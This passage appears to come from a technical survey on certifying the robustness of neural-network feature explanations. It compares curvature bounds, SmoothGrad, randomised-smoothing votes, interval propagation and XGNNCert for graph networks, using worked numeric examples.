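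The certified radius can be short even when the explanation is not fragile. In the smoothed lender's formula, x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂), debt ranks first whenever x₁ is larger than x₂. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.5), the shortest change that reverses this ranking therefore has length 0.283 for every β. The formula's curvature is at most β/2, and the certified radius shrinks as this bound grows. It is 0.279 when β is 1, 0.136 when β is 10 and 0.0014 when β is 1,000.

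Much of the slack comes from using one bound for every pair of features. The ratio that Chen and colleagues tried in training avoids this by dividing each gap by the rate at which that gap can change. In the three-node example, for changes to the target's features, the general formula gives a certified distance of 0.16, while using the pair's own rate, which is at most 2.24, gives 0.45. The true distance is 0.49. However, this method requires bounding a separate rate for every pair.

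ReLU networks have no curvature bound, but the gradient of a score stays exactly constant until some unit reaches its corner, so the distance to the nearest corner is a certified radius. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) describes a method of this kind by Lee and colleagues. For the applicant at (0.9, 0.5), the certified radius is 0.283, which is exact. In a large network, the certified radius can be far too small, because every unit has a corner and most corners near an input change the gradient without reordering the top features.

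### SmoothGrad and its bound

SmoothGrad returns an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input:

ḡ(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε), where each feature's noise ε has standard deviation s and follows a normal distribution.

As *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) notes, this is the ordinary gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the average of f over the same noise. Averaging rounds off the corners in f, so the smoothed model has bounded curvature even if f uses ReLU.

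To find it, write φ for the bell curve that gives the density of the noise. Moving the input from x to x + δ leaves the gradient at each point z unchanged and only shifts the weights in the average:

ḡ(x + δ) − ḡ(x) = ∫ ∇f(z) [ φ(z − x − δ) − φ(z − x) ] dz.

If f has Lipschitz constant L, no gradient is longer than L. The change is therefore at most L times the total absolute difference between the two bell curves. That total depends only on how far apart their centres are, relative to s, and it is at most √(2/π) ‖δ‖/s. Since √(2/π) is about 0.8,

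‖ḡ(x + δ) − ḡ(x)‖ ≤ 0.8 (L/s) ‖δ‖.

The constant cannot be improved in general, because the function L|x| reaches it at zero. The 2021 paper proves a related result for one-layer ReLU networks, also proportional to 1/s, but without a numerical constant.

With L = 8 and s = 0.5, the bound is 12.8 per unit of perturbation, so a change of length 0.01 moves the exact average by at most 0.13, compared with 0.28 for the softplus network with the same Lipschitz bound. With 12.8 as the curvature bound, the ranking formula gives a radius of 0.011 for a gap of 0.2. Widening the noise or reducing L, for example by constraining the weights, lowers the bound on the movement proportionally.

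For the lender's original ReLU formula, L is 1. When the applicant moves from (0.901, 0.900) to (0.900, 0.901), the plain gradient changes by 1.41. With s = 0.5, the smoothed gradient moves only from (0.5006, 0.4994) to (0.4994, 0.5006), a change of 0.0016, which is within the limit of 0.0023. The top feature still switches because debt and credit use are nearly tied. The smoothed model also gives this applicant a score of 1.18 instead of 0.901, so the guarantee again applies to a different function from the one used for the decision.

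Software cannot compute the exact average, so it uses a finite number q of noisy copies. The root-mean-square length of the error can be as large as L/√q. For L = 8 and 50 copies that is 1.1, almost nine times the theorem's bound of 0.13 for a perturbation of 0.01. Reducing the error to a tenth of that bound would take about 390,000 copies. The errors in the two explanations add to the bound and do not shrink with the perturbation. They also make the guarantee probable rather than certain. Reusing the same noise for both explanations makes the comparison steadier, but an average of 50 ReLU gradients still jumps slightly whenever one copy crosses a corner.

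### Voting over noisy copies

Someone who only needs a list of top features can discard the sizes of the gradients. Sparsified SmoothGrad, a method by Levine and colleagues, does this. For each noisy copy of the input, it marks the top features with 1 and the rest with 0, then averages each feature's marks over all the copies. The average, p, is the proportion of copies in which the feature made the list.

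Shares change slowly whatever the network is. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Levine and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/s per unit of perturbation. In the worst case, one feature's value falls at this rate and another's rises at it, so feature i stays above feature j for changes up to

(s/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_i) − Φ⁻¹(p_j) ).

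The formula for this radius contains no weight norm or Lipschitz constant. The technique is called randomised smoothing, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which concerns predictions, states that it certifies the average of any bounded function under noise. This applies here because a mark of 0 or 1 is bounded however large the weights are.

For the applicant at (0.9, 0.5), with noise of s = 0.5, debt is the top feature in 71% of noisy copies and credit use in 29%. The certified radius is 0.283, which is exactly the true distance, and it applies directly to the ReLU formula. Sampling error makes a large difference here too. If the observed shares equal the true ones, the radius certified with 95% confidence is 0.26 with 8,192 copies but only 0.006 with 50.

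For a top-K list, the theorem of Levine and colleagues guarantees that at least i of the K features remain if the feature ranked i is certified to stay above the one ranked 2K − i. Guaranteeing three of four features this way requires certifying that the third stays above the fifth. As stated, the theorem cannot certify the complete list, because setting i = K compares a feature with itself. The argument also works if rank 2K − i is replaced by 2K − i + 1, because an overlap below i would require more than K − i new features in the list, at least one of which must have originally had that rank or a lower one. All four features are then guaranteed to remain if the fourth is certified to stay above the fifth.

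The number of copies was the main practical obstacle. Levine and colleagues bound the sampling error in every share at once by

c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / 2q ),

where n is the number of features and p is now the confidence level. For a 224 × 224 colour image, 95% confidence and the 50 copies that SmoothGrad's inventors suggested, c is 0.395. A feature would have to lead another by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the certificate could separate them. With 8,192 copies c falls to 0.031. Having fewer features helps only a little, because n appears inside a logarithm: for the 27 features of German credit, the two values are 0.26 and 0.021.

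Averaging gradients scaled to lie between 0 and 1 gave unsatisfactory certificates on ImageNet, even with 8,192 copies. Marking the top features instead gave much better ones. Levine and colleagues also tested whether training a network to resist attacks on its predictions would protect its explanations. On images of handwritten digits, this training raised the top-K overlap under attack from 57.3% to 58.5%. A defence aimed at the explanations raised it above 80%, but came with no certificate.

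An overlap of 80% doesn't show which features are safe. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately. Their method certifies a pixel as important if it is in the top group in more than a fraction τ of noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside the group in more than a fraction τ of them. Otherwise it abstains. Each certified label holds for changes shorter than s Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.34 for s = 0.5 and τ = 0.75.

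At this threshold the method would abstain on debt for the applicant at (0.9, 0.5), whose share is 71%. Lowering τ to 0.7 would certify debt, with a radius of 0.26. For the applicant at (0.901, 0.900) the method would abstain at any useful threshold, which seems right because a slight change in features could flip the explanation. Anani and colleagues apply the method to 12 explainers, including plain gradients and Grad-CAM, on five ImageNet classifiers. They find that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards under special rules, and RISE, which measures the effect of random masks, best balance certified robustness, localisation and faithfulness.

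### Passing intervals through both passes

Smoothing changes the explanation to certify it, but Wicker, Heo and colleagues certify the ordinary gradient in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022). They replace each feature with an interval, such as its value plus or minus 0.1, and compute an interval for every number in the forward pass. They use the intervals entering the activation functions to bound those functions' slopes, and the backward pass combines these bounds into an interval for each entry of the gradient. These intervals contain every gradient that an allowed change to the features can produce.

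The three-node example is small enough to work through by hand. Each of the target's features can change by up to 0.1, while its neighbour's features stay fixed.

1. The values entering softplus were 0 and 1.1. They now lie in [−0.2, 0.2] and [1.0, 1.2].
2. The slopes lie in [0.450, 0.550] and [0.731, 0.769].
3. The target's gradient entries lie in [1.80, 2.20] and [−3.07, −2.92].

The second feature therefore ranks first for every allowed change, since 2.92 is larger than 2.20. The same calculation guarantees this ranking for changes of up to about 0.37 per feature, which covers every perturbation of length 0.37. This limit is more than twice the 0.16 from the curvature bound because the intervals account for each unit's position on its curve.

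For a gradient of the loss, the method also tracks an interval for the prediction error, so it accounts for changes in the class probabilities, which Agarwal and colleagues held fixed in their proof. It handles ReLU by giving any unit whose input might cross zero the whole range of slopes from 0 to 1. For the applicant at (0.901, 0.900), this leaves both gradient entries anywhere between 0 and 1, so the method cannot certify which is larger.

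The bounds are valid but not tight, because interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between quantities. If x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, it puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2 instead of at zero. Every layer can loosen the bounds in this way, and message passing can loosen them further, because a feature that returns to the target through a neighbour is treated as an independent quantity. However, the calculation needs only about as much computation as four forward passes.

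Wicker and colleagues reduce the slack by adding the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. They tested six datasets, none of them a graph. Of the two financial datasets, one was for predicting income and the other was the German credit data without the links between customers. The certificate had to guarantee that no small change would put gender among the top five features. Only the networks trained with the interval penalty had certifiable explanations, and on these two datasets the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

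The training reduced accuracy more on images. For handwritten digits, accuracy fell by about 2% for each increase of 0.01 in the interval half-width used in training. On two medical datasets it fell by 3% and 5%. An ordinary network for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays withstood the attacks well, but the method could not certify it, so a failure to certify is weak evidence that an explanation is fragile. The penalty is zero only when the gradient is constant over the whole interval, so the training pushes the network towards being locally linear.

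The method assumes monotonic activations and layers that are linear apart from a constant. With the edges fixed, Kipf and Welling's graph convolution meets this assumption, so the calculation should carry over to node features. Layer normalisation does not meet it. If the neighbours' features may change too, sum aggregation adds their intervals, so the resulting interval can be very wide for a node with many neighbours.

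### XGNNCert and changes to edges

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) certifies explanations against added and deleted edges. Its method, XGNNCert, classifies whole graphs and outputs k explanatory edges. Like the noise methods, it takes a vote, but over a fixed division of the graph instead of random copies.

A hash function assigns every pair of nodes to one of T groups. For each group, the method builds a subgraph containing all the nodes and the graph's real edges from that group. It then adds every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups. These added edges don't depend on the input graph's edges, so changing one real edge affects exactly one subgraph, and changing M edges affects at most M.

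The network classifies each subgraph, and the majority class becomes the label. The explainer then scores the edges of the subgraphs assigned to that class, and an edge gets a vote each time its score is near the top. The k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

Changing M edges can take at most M votes from one candidate and give at most M to another, so a lead of more than 2M votes is safe. Leaving aside how the method breaks ties, the theorem guarantees the label and at least λ of the k explanatory edges for any M that satisfies both

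n_y − n_b > 2M and n_l − n_h > 2M.

Here n_y and n_b are the votes for the first and second labels, and n_l is the vote count of the explanatory edge ranked λ. The competing edges are the other real edges and the M absent edges with the most votes, which an attacker might add. Among these, n_h is the vote count of the edge ranked k − λ + 1. If the labels have 50 and 20 votes and the two edges have 40 and 25, the label is guaranteed for up to 14 changes but the explanation for only seven, so the certificate covers seven. The certificate assumes that the attacker does not delete the explanatory edges.

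XGNNCert's guarantee uses no sampling and holds with certainty. On artificial graphs containing a house-shaped pattern, with about 16 edges each, it ensures that at least two edges of the correct explanation remain in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary edge changes. The paper gives the size of the correct explanation as five edges in one place and six in another. When an attack changed two edges, XGNNCert replaced between 0% and 7.4% of the explanatory edges on five datasets, while an existing defence without a certificate replaced between 48% and 84%.

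Li and colleagues state that the method preserves the accuracy of the original explainer and classifier. This is roughly true for the house graphs, where explanation accuracy with PGExplainer fell from 0.740 to 0.725 in the default setting. But on a set of molecules, explanation accuracy fell from 0.531 to 0.373, and the prediction accuracy of a graph isomorphism network fell from 0.800 to 0.714.

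The artificial edges also make the subgraphs much larger, but without them explanation accuracy drops to 0.10 or less and the certified number of changes is zero. Each subgraph has to hold about 30% of all possible edges. That is manageable for a molecule, but a graph the size of Cora would need about 1.1 million edges per subgraph, compared with the 5,429 real edges in Cora. The method takes T times as long to run as the base explainer, with T = 70 by default, although the subgraphs can be processed in parallel.

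The theorem does not extend to node features. Every subgraph contains every node, so a change in one node's features could alter all the votes. In February 2025, Li and colleagues described XGNNCert as, to their knowledge, the first certified defence for explanations of graph networks. Abbahaddou and colleagues mention feature certificates by Scholten and colleagues and by Bojchevski and colleagues, but these apply to predictions, not explanations.

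### Tightness, cost and gaps

With the edges fixed, a graph network is a function only of its features, so the methods developed for images can also certify explanations under feature perturbations. For the three-node example, the table gives the largest perturbation of the target's features for which each method guarantees that the second feature ranks first. The true limit for the plain gradient is 0.49, and the noise has s = 0.5.

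| Certificate | Certified radius | Main cost | Proof | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature bound | 0.16 | One gradient and the weight norms | Certain | ReLU networks |
| SmoothGrad with a Lipschitz bound | 0.05, for the exact average | One gradient per noisy copy | Probable, once sampled | The unsmoothed gradient |
| Interval propagation | 0.37 | About four forward passes | Certain | Many deep networks without special training |
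| Voting, 50 copies | 0.16 | 50 gradients | 95% confidence | The unsmoothed ranking |
| Voting, 8,192 copies | 0.46 | 8,192 gradients | 95% confidence | The unsmoothed ranking |
| XGNNCert | None | T runs of the explainer | Certain | Feature changes |

The example favours voting because the inputs where the two features tie form a straight line, which is the case where the formula is exact. It also favours interval propagation, since each hidden unit depends on only one of the target's features. Neither advantage is likely to hold in a deep network with hundreds of features.

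Cora is harder for the noise methods. Adding one word is a change of length 1, and with s = 0.5, a feature's mark must be the same in more than 97.7% of copies to be certified against that change. The noise, spread over 1,433 features, has a typical length of about 19, so nearly every copy is far from any real document. Noise that adds or removes words at random would suit such data better, but it needs a different formula for the radius.

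The radii in the table also assume that only the target changes. If node 2 can also change, the true limit drops from 0.49 to 0.45, so the radius of 0.46 no longer holds.
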